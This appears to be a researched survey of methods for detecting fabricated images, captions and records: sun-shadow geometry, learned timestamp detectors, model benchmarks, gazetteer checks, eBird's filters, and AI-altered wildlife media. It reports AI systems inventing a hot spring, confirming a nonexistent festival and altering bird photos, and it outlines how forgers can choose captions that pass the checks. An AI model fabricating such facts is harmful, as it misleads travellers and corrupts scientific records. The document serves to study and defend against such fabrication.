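Jamaica lies at about 18° N, and on 28 October, the day Melissa struck, the sun's declination is about −13°. At solar noon the formula reduces to α = 90° − (φ − δ), which gives 59°, so a 2 m pole casts a shadow of 1.2 m. Suppose a photograph is said to show a Jamaican street at noon that day, but a 2 m pole in it casts a 4 m shadow. Then tan α is 0.5 and the sun is about 27° high. Solving the formula for H gives 56°, or roughly 3 hours 45 minutes from solar noon, so the photograph was not taken in Jamaica at noon on that date.

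By this formula, the same shadow length can fit more than one time and date. The sun is 27° high at about 8:10 in the morning and again at 3:40 in the afternoon, and only the shadow's compass direction separates the two. The declination is about −13° in mid-February as well as late October, so a photograph taken in February could be mistaken for one taken in October. The sun's position at a given date and hour also barely changes from year to year. Hurricane Sandy hit Jamaica on 24 October 2012, and a picture of its damage would have the right sun for the same hour in the week of Melissa.

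Solar noon isn't always close to noon on the clock. In Jamaica on that date they differ by a few minutes, but in the far west of China, which officially uses Beijing time, the sun is highest at about 3 p.m. At 70° N in late June, the sun is 3.4° above the horizon at midnight, so a sunlit photograph taken there at midnight is plausible.

### Measuring one shadow

Perspective distorts lengths in a photograph, so a program can't simply divide the pole's height in pixels by the shadow's. *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2018) describes ImageGuard, a system that corrects for this using one upright object and its shadow. ImageGuard uses the camera's geometry to calculate how the object and shadow lie in three dimensions, assuming that the ground is level and the camera wasn't tilted sideways. It needs only the ratio of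 their lengths, so it avoids the errors of scale that affected PIVOT's measurements of bouncing balls.

ImageGuard then calculates where the sun should have been at the claimed time and place. It accepts the claim if the two positions are within 9.4° of each other and the two elevations within 5°. On about 200 photographs from 16 cities in China, the US and Japan, it flagged 91.5% of false claims and 7.5% of true ones. A flag multiplies the odds that the claim is false by about 12. A pass multiplies them by 0.09, so it is much stronger evidence than a pass from Vera or PIVOT.

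The thresholds determine how small a false claim the check can catch. The sun moves 9.4° across the sky in about 40 minutes, so the check is fairly precise about the hour. It is much less precise about the date, because the sun's height at a given hour changes slowly from day to day. The noon elevation takes nearly two weeks to change by 5° in March, and more than five weeks from the December solstice. Consistent with this, ImageGuard was best at catching false times of day.

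Sloping ground can cause an error nearly as large as the 5° allowance. If the ground under the 2 m pole sloped down away from the sun by 5°, the 4 m shadow would stretch to about 4.9 m, and a program that assumed level ground would put the sun at 22° above the horizon instead of 27°. Working out the sun's compass direction requires knowing which way the camera faced, and that comes from metadata that a forger can edit along with the time.

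The main limit is probably coverage, because the photograph has to show an upright object, its shadow and fairly flat ground in sunshine, which rules out most pictures taken during a hurricane. Broader methods can also lack the evidence they need. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Information Verification* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a news-verification contest with 50 test items, mostly footage of war. It reports that about 70% of the sample items could be verified by place but only 30% by time, although the contest allowed web searches.

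### Learning what each hour looks like

A cloudy photograph still contains clues to when it was taken, such as the brightness of the sky or bare branches. In *Content-Aware Detection of Temporal Metadata Manipulation*, Padilha, Salem and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to use these clues. The network takes an outdoor photograph, its claimed month and hour, its coordinates and a satellite image of the place, and estimates the probability that the claimed time is false. For each genuine training photograph, the team made a false example by pairing the same image with the timestamp of another photograph chosen at random.

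The network correctly classified 81.1% of a test set that was half genuine and half false, compared with 59.0% for an earlier method. Location mattered because snow in December, for example, is normal in Canada but odd in Australia. Without coordinates or a satellite image, the network's accuracy fell to 67.5%.

The network was mainly successful at detecting timestamps that were far from the true time. It caught more than 75% of those that moved a photograph to a different season or by at least six hours, but under 20% of those that moved it by a single hour or month. Further training on small shifts made it considerably better at detecting them but lowered its overall accuracy to 77.78%.

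Part of the 81.1% also came from the network having seen some of the same cameras in training. About a third of the images came from 50 fixed webcams that appeared in both training and testing. When the team used each camera's images for only one of the two, accuracy fell to 67.9%. At that accuracy, if the network makes both kinds of error equally often, a flag multiplies the odds by only about 2.

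Another experiment suggests that the network relied on more than the sun. An error of 1° in the coordinates, at most 111 km, changes the sun's elevation by no more than 1°, which would barely affect a check based on the solar formula. Yet it cut the network's accuracy from 81.1% to 66.3%, mostly because the network flagged more true timestamps. Padilha and colleagues suggest that the network treats a mismatch between the scene and the satellite image, such as a city street paired with farmland, as a sign of tampering. Retraining with slightly wrong coordinates made accuracy stable at about 76%.

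The network also estimates 40 attributes of the scene, such as "night" or "snow", once from the photograph and once from the claimed time and place. For a photograph of a December night that was claimed to be from 7 a.m. in August, the second estimate described a sunny summer day. These attributes don't decide the verdict, but a reviewer can read them to see what to look at.

Shatwell, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *GT-Loc*, remove the need for a known location by estimating the time and place together from the image alone. Their model turns images, times and coordinates into vectors of the same kind, and picks the time and the place whose vectors are most similar to the image's. Training has to respect the fact that hours and months repeat. On an ordinary number line 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. are 22 hours apart, so the team measures each difference, as a fraction Δ of the full day or year, by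 the shorter way round:

distance = √( min(|Δ_month|, 1 − |Δ_month|)² + min(|Δ_hour|, 1 − |Δ_hour|)² ).

On images from webcams it had not seen in training, GT-Loc was off by an average of 1.40 months for time of year and 2.72 hours for time of day, compared with 3 months and 6 hours for random guesses. It placed 14.41% of photographs within 1 km of where they were taken on one standard test set and 0.88% on a harder one.

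Using such a model as a check means comparing its estimate with the caption and deciding how large a gap is suspicious. Since the model's average error is 2.72 hours, the gap would need to be well over that. The lie about the Jamaican pole, which was off by 3 hours 45 minutes, would be a borderline case. If there is a usable shadow, measuring it is the better check.

### Multimodal models on nine questions

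General multimodal models can also estimate where and when a photograph was taken. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, most of them without landmarks or readable text. Models had to give each photograph's season, month, local time and phase of daylight, along with its continent, country, climate zone, type of environment and coordinates. The team derived the correct answers from the photographs' timestamps and coordinates, using astronomical calculations for the daylight phase, and people checked them. Undergraduates and a group of geology and geography graduates answered the same questions.

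| Who answered | Country right | Season right | Month right | Time right within 1 hour | Average error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 77.59% | 51.13% | 24.26% | 22.19% | 4 h 3 min |
| o4-mini | 71.82% | 65.81% | 48.20% | 23.91% | 4 h 4 min |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 68.34% | 58.02% | 38.88% | 33.74% | 3 h 58 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.00% | 47.17% | 19.17% | 29.35% | 3 h 42 min |
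| Undergraduates | 45.98% | 68.89% | 28.39% | 41.92% | 2 h 41 min |
| Geology and geography graduates | 67.89% | 86.56% | 46.06% | 57.89% | 1 h 36 min |

The best models beat the graduates at naming the country and narrowly beat them at naming the month, but every model did far worse than the graduates at naming the time of day. Scores for the country ranged from 13% to 78%. Scores for the time of day ranged from 8%, which is what random guessing would get, to 33.74%, which came from a model with only 9 billion parameters. The model that was best at countries was among the weaker ones on time of day, so how well a model identifies where a photograph was taken is a poor guide to how well it identifies the time.

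The models seem to make little use of solar geometry. When the sun or shadows were the main clue in a photograph, GPT-5-mini got the season right 60.5% of the time. Its estimate of the time of day was within an hour of the right time in fewer than 25% of cases, whatever the main clue was. For photographs taken at night, models tended to give a common hour such as 8:30 p.m. In about 16% of GPT-5-mini's answers, the time disagreed by more than an hour with the daylight phase it had just given.

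A person could use such contradictions to discard bad estimates, but consistent answers can be just as wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, contradicted itself in this way in only 0.21% of its answers, but 95% of all its answers gave coordinates that were more than 1,000 km off.

TimeSpot doesn't test models on the year, which is what usually gives away recycled footage. *GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) tested 15 models on the year and place of 370 photographs spanning more than 120 years. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.876 out of 1 for the year and 0.853 for the place, while the best open model scored 0.588 and 0.700. The year score falls in proportion to the error, so 0.876 isn't the share of years the model got right. The photographs came from a website that explains the answers to a guessing game, and some models may have been trained on them. Still, cars and shop signs give clues to the year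 that the sun doesn't, and the strongest models can use them.

### Asking whether the caption is true

A platform usually has an easier task than estimating the place from scratch, because the caption already proposes one. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) asked five newer models a yes-or-no question: was this photo taken within 150 m of a named place? The false claims named places between 150 m and 6 km from the camera. A separate control kept the claim but replaced the photo with one from another continent.

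| Model | True claims rejected | False claims rejected, place within 6 km | False claims rejected, photo from another continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.5% | 64.9% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8% | 86.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 29.6% | 56.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.6% | 81.2% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 38.9% | 81.9% |

Rejecting a claim counts as flagging it. A flag from Gemini 3.6 Flash multiplies the odds that a nearby claim is false by 10, and one from Claude Opus 5 by only 1.6, because that model rejected more than half of the true claims. Claude Opus 5 was stricter, but it was no worse than most of the other models at telling places apart.

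All the models did poorly when the named place was close to the true one. Zhang and Wang measured how well each model separated true claims from false ones, regardless of how readily it accepted claims. Converted to AUC, the overall result is about 0.59 for places 150 to 300 m away and 0.80 for places 3 to 6 km away. A caption that moves a photograph from Vietnam to Jamaica is therefore much easier to catch than one that moves it a few streets. The models gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 84% of the false claims they accepted, so a platform couldn't find most of these errors by sorting on confidence.

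### Captions that fit

These tests used genuine photographs, and the false claims came from random swaps or fixed distances. A forger who invents a scene can choose the caption after seeing the picture. If the generated street has a 2 m pole with a 4 m shadow, the formula gives 3:40 p.m. for Jamaica on 28 October, and a caption with that time will pass. The learned checkers make this even easier. Padilha and colleagues show that their network can score every combination of month and hour for a photograph that has lost its timestamp, and a forger could use those scores to choose the safest combination to claim. A forger can also remove the shadow by asking the generator for an overcast sky.

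A forger has less freedom when the lie concerns a real event, because its time and place are public. Li, Qu and colleagues describe a video of an explosion in the Chinese city of Baoding in April 2017 that people shared as footage of an explosion in Xuzhou on 15 June that year. At solar noon the sun is about 79° high in Xuzhou in mid-June and about 60° high in Baoding in April, a difference ImageGuard could detect if the video showed a clear shadow. The forger can still look for older footage with the sun at a similar height, and many car parks, beaches and roadsides look alike in different cities. When the sun's position doesn't reveal the false claim, reverse image search may still find the original if it is online.

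A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. Cameras keep the wrong time when their owners travel, some files record universal time instead of local time, and people post pictures hours after taking them. The check only finds a conflict between a picture and a claim, so a person still has to work out whether the picture is fabricated, the caption is false or the mismatch is harmless.

### Looking up the place

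Some fabrications describe a place that doesn't exist. In July 2025 the website of the Australian travel company Tasmania Tours published an AI-generated article recommending Weldborough Hot Springs as a "peaceful escape" in the forests of north-east Tasmania. Weldborough is a real town, but it has never had hot springs. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) reports that local hotel owner Kristy Probert was getting about five phone calls a day about them from September, and at least two or three visitors. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that a group of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour to find them. The company's owner said that a contractor had used AI to write the marketing material, and that the article went online while the owner was abroad and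 couldn't review it.

A check based on general knowledge alone would probably have passed the article, because Tasmania does have a thermal spring, at Hastings in the south, and the article listed it alongside the invented one. A gazetteer, a list of named places with their coordinates and types, would have been more useful. A program could extract the name, the type of place and the nearest town from the article, then search the gazetteer for any hot spring within, say, 20 km of Weldborough. It should have found none, while the same search around Hastings should have found the real spring. The program has to look up the whole claim, because a search for "Weldborough" alone would find the town and pass the article.

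Asking a language model whether the place exists is a weaker check. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models with multiple-choice questions built from two open map databases, OpenStreetMap and Foursquare. A typical question offered one real place in Beijing, one that a language model had invented, and "none of the other options". On these questions, the best model scored 47.67% and GPT-4o scored 40.83%, compared with 41% for random answers. The models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones probably know more, but they may still share the errors of the model that invented the name. A map database won't list the invented place unless someone copies it in.

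Maps have gaps, so a place missing from one may still exist. Zhang and Wang note that OpenStreetMap has no boundaries for SoHo or Tribeca, two of New York's best-known neighbourhoods, though it may still mark them as points. A gazetteer check would wrongly flag genuine recommendations for new, informal or very small places, especially in regions that volunteers have mapped thinly. A travel company could easily correct these errors by having someone phone the local pub before publishing.

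A lookup also can't catch an invented event at a real place. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026), a machine-written entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, describes thousands of tourists travelling to the village of Jurilovca for a fish soup festival after ChatGPT and other AI systems confirmed it. The village exists, but the organisers didn't hold the festival in 2026. To catch the error, a checker would have had to find that year's programme or ask someone in the village.

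## Wildlife: species, season and behaviour, from eBird's filters to generated animal videos

eBird also asks local people about doubtful sightings. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a research centre in New York State, launched eBird in 2002 to collect sightings from birdwatchers, and the total passed 2 billion in June 2025, according to Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026). A program compares every sighting with what people normally see at that place and time of year, and passes the odd ones to a volunteer who knows the area. This check was in use long before anyone could generate a convincing picture of a bird, so there has been time to see what goes wrong.

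### A maximum for every bird and every date

Each eBird sighting gives a species, a count, a place and a date, so eBird can check nearly every record without first extracting these facts. It flags a sighting if the species is rare in the region, the date is outside the species' usual season, or the count is too high.

eBird's filter for a region sets the highest count to expect of each species at each time of year and flags anything above it, so the same limits catch unusual species, dates and counts. In Lubbock County, Texas, the filter allows up to 10 Chihuahuan ravens, and up to 50 horned larks in June. The limit for the common raven is zero all year, so even a single bird is flagged. The limit for barn swallows is zero between October and March.

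Volunteers who know the local birds set these numbers, and in some regions they update them every week. They can also allow for who is likely to be reporting. Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations* explains that filters might be tighter for the red-headed woodpecker during mass events such as the Great Backyard Bird Count, because many beginners then report it when they have seen the more common red-bellied woodpecker.

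The observer sees the flag immediately and has to add a comment. The sighting then stays off the public maps until a reviewer, another volunteer, accepts it. Reviewers may email to ask for a description, a photograph or a recording. If the evidence is too weak, they mark the sighting "unconfirmed", and only the person who reported it can still see it.

Kelling (2018), in *Improving Data Quality in eBird*, reported that more than 1,300 volunteers had reviewed almost 23 million sightings since 2002, spending over 190,000 hours, or about 30 seconds per sighting. eBird has since reported over 2,000 reviewers, an increase of about half, while its database has grown fourfold. If reviewers had kept checking the same share of sightings, they would have reviewed about 92 million by June 2025.

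Published figures on how often a flagged bird is a mistake differ widely. *Emergent Filters*, by Kelling, Yu and colleagues, reports that in 2010 eBird's filters flagged 720,000 of 18 million sightings, and that reviewers marked 10,800 of the flagged sightings, or 1.5%, as invalid. In 2018 Kelling reported that reviewers validated only 57% of the sightings they evaluated. Some of the 2010 flags were probably still waiting for a reviewer, and many of the 43% not validated in the 2018 figure may have been real birds with poor notes. Even on the 2018 figure, more than half of the reviewed sightings were acceptable, so a flag from eBird mostly means that a bird is unusual.

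### Learning the filter from past sightings

By 2011 the reviewers were struggling, with more than 3 million sightings arriving in May of that year alone. Kelling and colleagues tried replacing the experts' limits with ones calculated from eBird's data. They tested this on Jefferson County, New York, which had contributed over 73,000 sightings.

For each day of the year, the learned filter calculates the share of checklists from that day and the three days on either side that mention a given species. It then assigns each day the highest share of any day in the same seven-day window, which widens the season slightly. With a cut-off at 5%, it flagged more than 3,000 sightings, while the expert's filter had flagged 750.

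Some of the extra flags were justified. The expert had allowed swamp and savannah sparrows all year round, though nobody had ever reported either there before mid-April. Other flags show a weakness in learning from reports. Chipping sparrows breed near lawns and gardens and are easy to recognise until the end of July, when they stop singing, disperse and moult into duller plumage. People then notice and report them less, so the learned filter ends their season while they are still around. The expert had based the season on the birds' biology.

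To cut the number of flags, the team added an estimate of each observer's expertise. They started from a standard ecological model that separately models whether a species occupies a site and whether a visitor detects it. It assumes that nobody reports a bird that isn't there. Their version allowed for false reports and rated each observer's expertise as high or low, based on how many checklists and species the person had submitted and how many of their records reviewers had rejected. eBird staff labelled 100 experts and 208 novices by hand to train it.

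The model rated 10 of the 36 people who had reported from Jefferson County as highly experienced. The system accepted all unusual sightings from those ten and sent the rest to review, which brought the review workload back to about what it was under the expert's filter. It must therefore have accepted roughly three-quarters of the unusual sightings because the model had rated the ten people who reported them as highly experienced.

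The remaining flags caught subtler mistakes. American tree sparrows and chipping sparrows look alike, and the low-rated observers reported tree sparrows earlier in the autumn than the high-rated ones did. The experts' filters tend to miss such mistakes because both birds are common. But Kelling and colleagues had no independent record of which birds were there, so they could show that the flags looked sensible but not how many were right. The model also gave low ratings to several people known as good birders, because its ratings reflect participation in eBird as well as skill.

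### When an expert's word is enough

Like a flag, an observer's report has a likelihood ratio, which depends on the observer's skill. Suppose an expert reports a species on half of visits when it is present and on one visit in 10,000 when it isn't, while a beginner reports it on 30% and one in 500. The expert's report multiplies the odds that the species is present by 5,000, and the beginner's by 150. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

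| Chance that the species is there, before any report | After an expert's report | After a beginner's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Expertise matters most in the middle row. Even an expert who reports a bird that almost never occurs is probably mistaken, so a rule that accepts everything from trusted people will fail on the most surprising reports. Kelling and colleagues warn against accepting all records from one class of users, and add that someone who is an expert in their home area may be less expert elsewhere. eBird's reviewers follow something close to the table. They require more evidence for rarer reports, so the first record of a species needs more than a common bird out of season. Sometimes they accept only a diagnostic photograph or recording.

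Birds from the bottom row do turn up. In December 2021 a Steller's sea eagle, a huge raptor from the coasts of north-east Asia, appeared in Massachusetts and then in Maine. Any sensible filter would have flagged it, yet it was one of the most valuable sightings of the year. A filter would also flag the first members of a species to spread into a new region. A program that deleted outliers would therefore remove much of what ecologists want to learn from the database.

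This is why eBird asks for evidence. Its instructions tell people who are confident in a flagged species or count to keep it unchanged and write down what they saw. Reviewers can decide only whether a sighting appears in public. When a volunteer changes a filter, eBird runs all the region's old records through the new version, so a sighting can get its first flag years after someone submitted it.

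### An audit with invented birds

The filter's detection rate is hard to measure because nobody knows which sightings are false. In *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Streby and three anonymous colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to measure it with known fakes. In 2017 they created accounts for 196 imaginary birdwatchers across the United States and submitted 19,491 invented sightings. All but 195 fitted the filters, and those 195 were just outside them, such as a fox sparrow in an Ohio county a few days after its expected season ended.

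eBird accepted all 19,295 of the expected sightings in the analysis. A dispute with the university's ethics board left the team with only 93 of the unexpected ones, and reviewers accepted 27 of those (29%) without asking any questions. The other 66 never became public in the two and a half years that the team waited, either because a reviewer rejected them or because nobody got to them.

The first result is more important. The team built each list by copying about three-quarters of its species from a recent list for the same site, which any visitor to the website can do. This takes an adaptive adversary little effort, yet the filter detected none of the lists. The second result is also uncomfortable, because the only evidence given for each unexpected bird was a phrase such as "Saw Well", and eBird's own instructions say that "seen well" isn't enough.

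Streby and colleagues conclude that eBird accepts at most 29% of true sightings that fall outside its filters. Their data can't show this, because every bird in the study was invented. The audit measured how reviewers treat claims without evidence, and a real observer with a good photograph would presumably be believed more often. In a comment under *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Alexander Lin-Moore argues that the system mostly caught the fakes it had flagged, as it was designed to.

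They make a better argument about birds that disappear. If a species dies out in a county but its filter stays the same, mistaken reports of it will still pass, and the maps may keep showing it there. Lin-Moore objects that they didn't compare eBird with any other source to see whether this happens. The problem is plausible for species that people often confuse. Streby and colleagues cite a study of two similar flycatchers in which, in some circumstances, up to 71.4% of the photographs contradicted the observer's own identification.

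Software now catches some of these errors and causes others. *eBird data will never be reliable for some species* (2025), a post on a blog about the project, reports that eBird began automatically checking uploaded photographs in April 2025 with Merlin, the Cornell Lab's identification app. But Merlin also identifies birds by sound, and Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* reports that people who rely on it alone send reviewers many records of unexpected species. Those records are fabrications by model error, and eBird's filter stops the ones that are out of place. It does not flag a record when Merlin mistakes one common local bird for another.

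### A blackbird in Brazil

Asking for evidence works as long as the evidence is hard to fake. Someone in central Brazil submitted a photograph of what looked like a red-winged blackbird, a North American species never before recorded there. The Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* explains that the bird was an epaulet oriole, which is common in the area. The photographer had asked an AI tool to make the picture "look better", and it had added parts of a blackbird. Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research* reports that the edit also removed the oriole's yellow.

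A range check would flag this sighting immediately. The problem arises when the reviewer then asks for a photograph and gets one that clearly shows the wrong bird. The photographer may also be honest, and would then pass any test of reputation.

Researchers who raised the case in a commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* found several hundred suspect images in iNaturalist, the Macaulay Library and Brazil's WikiAves, according to The Next Web. On iNaturalist, people post photographs of wildlife and help each other identify it, and the Macaulay Library is the Cornell Lab's media archive. Pictures generated from scratch were rarer than real photographs that someone had sharpened or tidied up with an AI tool.

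iNaturalist users have flagged only 1,400 of more than 610 million images for AI use, about one in 436,000. The true number must be higher, but even if it were a hundred times higher, an artefact detector would be almost useless on the whole collection. If it caught every altered image and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones, it would produce over 6 million false alarms, and about 2% of its flags would be right. Running it only on photographs of species outside their range would make far more sense, because those false pictures do the most damage to a map and altered images are probably most concentrated there.

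eBird has banned AI-generated and AI-altered media on the grounds that enhancement tools can invent plumage or remove the features that identify a bird while seeming only to sharpen the picture. It treats submitting artificially generated media as evidence as data falsification. iNaturalist has a similar policy, and Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography* reports that it downgrades flagged observations. The article also warns that altered pictures could end up in the training data of the programs that identify wildlife. The software that checks photographs would then learn from the fakes.

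### Generated animals on social media

Animal videos on social media don't go through a submission form or a reviewer. In a 2025 study in *Conservation Biology*, the zoologist José Guerrero-Casado and colleagues at the University of Córdoba in Spain examined AI-generated photographs and videos of wild animals posted there. Popular Science's *AI videos of animals could be dangerous. Here's how to spot them* lists three main problems: false impressions of how animals behave, animals with human qualities, and a growing distance between people and nature. An ecological check could look for the first two. In some videos, predators play with their prey, or bird parents kill "evil" snakes while commenters cheer. In The Wildlife Society's *AI videos reveal seeing should not be believing*, Guerrero-Casado describes others in which large carnivores walk into homes and attack pets or people. The study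 is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how common each error is or how reliably anyone could detect it.

Range is the obvious thing to check first, but it can't always show whether a video is real. Mongabay's *Wildlife attacks and strange animal behavior* (2026) reports that Houssein Rayaleh, who runs the conservation group Djibouti Nature, received a video of a lioness running in front of a vehicle on a road he knows well. Djibouti has no records of lions. Rayaleh was thrilled and forwarded the clip to the cat specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). They judged it a fake because the lion behaved oddly and its body was wrong in a few sequences. To someone who knows the country's wildlife, a lion out of range could be either a fake or a major discovery.

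Details exposed other videos as fake. A clip of an elephant wading into an Indonesian river to save a tiger passes a range check by species, because Sumatra has both animals. But Christine Breitenmoser-Würsten, who co-chairs the IUCN group, noticed that the tiger wasn't Sumatran. In India, a forest officer dismissed a video of a leopard chasing a train and dragging a passenger off, saying a leopard can't run fast enough. But leopards can sprint at close to 60 km/h, faster than many trains, so a program that applied this rule would first have to measure the train's speed.

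### What an automatic check would need

A program that did the specialists' job would have to identify the animal, work out where and when the scene is set, look up whether the species occurs there in that season, and judge whether it behaves as shown. Tools for most of these steps exist in some form, but they vary widely in quality.

AI models identify famous animals well and obscure ones poorly. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species found in Colombia. For species with very few photographs online, at the 10th percentile, the estimated accuracy was 6–12% in most groups and 41% for mammals. The model had to name a species even when it was unsure, so these figures are lower than they would be if it could decline. The problem may matter less for viral fakes, which mostly show often-photographed animals (lions, tigers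 and bears), although the Indonesian tiger shows that identifying the species isn't always enough.

Using location to identify an animal can also hide a fabrication. In an earlier trial on a camera-trap picture from Colombia, ChatGPT suggested a relative of the raccoon that isn't known to live there, and Paez Salamanca recommends geographic filters to stop such errors. These filters help when counting real animals, but a fabrication check that rules out lions in Djibouti would call the lioness something else and find nothing wrong. The program should identify the animal without using the location, then check whether the species lives there.

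eBird's filters show which bird species to expect in a place at a given time of year. A generated video of barn swallows in a snowy Lubbock farmyard in January would fail this check if its caption named the place and date. Many viral clips show an unnamed back garden, so neither range nor season can be checked. Range maps also exist for mammals, but they usually lack eBird's weekly detail.

Behaviour is the hardest part to check, though some checking of written records is already automated. *Data Guys*, from Virginia's wildlife agency (DWR), describes a program that looks for likely errors in the breeding behaviour codes in the eBird records for the state's bird atlas. People then review these by hand each winter. The codes come from a fixed list, whereas a video can show any behaviour. A program would have to recognise the action and compare it with some account of what the species does,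 and there is no table of how friendly each species can be.

*Is That Real?*, from the Maryland Department of Natural Resources, suggests a version of the test that people can do themselves, which is to ask whether the behaviour makes sense and look for other videos or writing about it. The search has to be limited to reliable sources, because generated clips and the pages built around them now appear in the results. Real animals can also fail the test. In 2015 keepers at a safari park in Russia's far east gave a tiger a live goat to eat, and the two became companions for weeks while visitors filmed them. A check that flagged every predator playing with its prey would have called that footage fake. Unusual behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of a fake than an impossible wingspan, which gave away the birds over Hurricane Melissa.

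Mongabay's *The new burden of proving wildlife is real* (2026) reports that artefact detectors help in some cases but that false positives and false negatives remain common. Many of the fakes also imitate low-quality security footage, as Guerrero-Casado pointed out, and blur hides both anatomical errors and the traces a detector looks for. Other fakes may be partly real. Rayaleh suspects that the Djibouti clip began as a genuine film of a goat or a jackal on the road, in which case the road, the light and the vehicle would all pass a detector's checks.

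Scientists who rely on motion-triggered camera traps face the same doubt. Urs Breitenmoser, the other co-chair of the IUCN group, warns that a camera-trap picture may no longer be enough to show that a species has returned to a country. For a forger who only wants to frighten people, a species that lives nearby is a better choice. Fake photographs of a leopard caused panic in Bavdhan, on the edge of the Indian city of Pune, and another fake showed a leopard in a Mumbai shopping mall. Wild leopards live around both cities, and in 2019 a real one got into a mall in Thane, next to Mumbai.

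## Image-text fact-checking: the AVerImaTeC shared task

Exposing a fake like the leopard in Bavdhan requires evidence about the picture itself, such as where it first appeared. Professional fact-checkers look for such evidence every day, and several research teams have tried to automate the work.

Many of them test their systems on AVerImaTeC, a set of 1,297 real claims that each pair a text with one or more images. In *AVerImaTeC*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2025) took the claims from fact-checkers' articles and reworded them to make sense on their own. Annotators recorded a verdict for each claim, along with the questions and answers that led to it. They agreed on the verdicts with a kappa of 0.742, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

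The claims then became the basis of a shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them on a hidden test set. Six teams reached the final phase, and the results came out in early 2026. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems and their scores.

### From a post to a verdict

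On 30 November 2026 an account on X posted what looked like a photograph of an airport security agent in a face-covering veil scanning a passenger, with the caption "Irony in a pic." Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined whether it showed a real agent of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports. The newest claims in AVerImaTeC date from March 2025, so the picture is not in the dataset, but it is the same kind of claim. The baseline system that the organisers supplied as a starting point would handle it in four steps.

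1. Generate questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal model from Google, writes five questions after seeing examples from the three most similar training claims. Here it might ask what the signs in the picture say, where else the picture has appeared, and whether the TSA lets its agents cover their faces.
2. Answer them. For the signs, the model inspects the image. For the picture's history, it reads web pages that contain the same image or a similar one, which the organisers found by reverse image search. For the agency's rules, it searches ordinary web text.
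3. Reach a verdict. The options are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".
4. Justify the verdict in a short text based on the answers.

A plausibility check would fit into the second step, under visual inspection. Lead Stories noticed that a sign in the picture reads "Welcome to United States of America", without "the", and that Customs and Border Protection, not the TSA, processes people entering the country. The wording is a fairly good clue, because a real airport would probably have corrected its sign. The agency is a weaker clue, because travellers who connect to another flight after landing in the US usually go through TSA screening after customs.

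The rest of the second step would probably find little, because a newly generated picture has no earlier copies and the task allows only sources published before the claim. Based on those sources alone, the justified verdict might be "not enough evidence".

### A verdict counts only with evidence

The organisers divided the claims by date into 793 for training, 152 for development and 352 for the test. They supplied a collection of web pages for each claim, with about 2,200 URLs per test claim, so that teams wouldn't have to pay for searches. Some of the pages come from searches in which the organisers had changed a name, date or event, to bring in pages that look relevant but aren't. The organisers left out fact-checking sites because these would have revealed the answers.

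They also added the pages that the human annotators had relied on. This makes the task easier than real fact-checking, because a system rarely gets a claim that nobody has written anything useful about.

A verdict scores a point only if it is correct and the system's evidence score is at least 0.3. The evidence score is the share of the annotators' pieces of evidence that also appear in the system's evidence, as matched by Gemma 3 27B. If a piece of evidence includes an image, the model also rates how similar the two images are from 0 to 10, and a rating below 8 doesn't count as a match.

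The threshold is lenient. A test claim has about three pieces of reference evidence on average, and matching one of three gives a score of 0.33, which passes. If a claim has four pieces, a system has to match two.

Without a threshold, the score would mean very little. The winning team's system gave the right verdict on 138 of the 152 claims in the development set, but 92.8% of those claims are false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have got 141 right. With the threshold, the system's score fell from 0.908 to 0.634.

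The threshold is reliable only if the model applying it judges evidence well. When people rated how fully the systems' evidence covered the reference evidence, the rank correlation was 0.499 between two people's ratings and 0.310 between people's ratings and the model's. For the winning team's evidence, the correlation between people and the model was only 0.06. That team submitted only text, which people often found sufficient, but the model's scoring required images wherever the reference evidence had them. The winner's score may therefore be too low, although the human ratings mostly agreed with the final ranking.

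### What the better systems did

| Team | Evidence score | Final score | Claims counted as correct, of 352 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 0.5358 | 0.5455 | 192 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.4629 | 0.5369 | 189 |
| AIC CTU | 0.3251 | 0.3466 | 122 |
| XxP | 0.2703 | 0.2557 | 90 |
| REVEAL | 0.2771 | 0.2358 | 83 |
| fv | 0.1626 | 0.1591 | 56 |
| Baseline | 0.1707 | 0.1136 | 40 |

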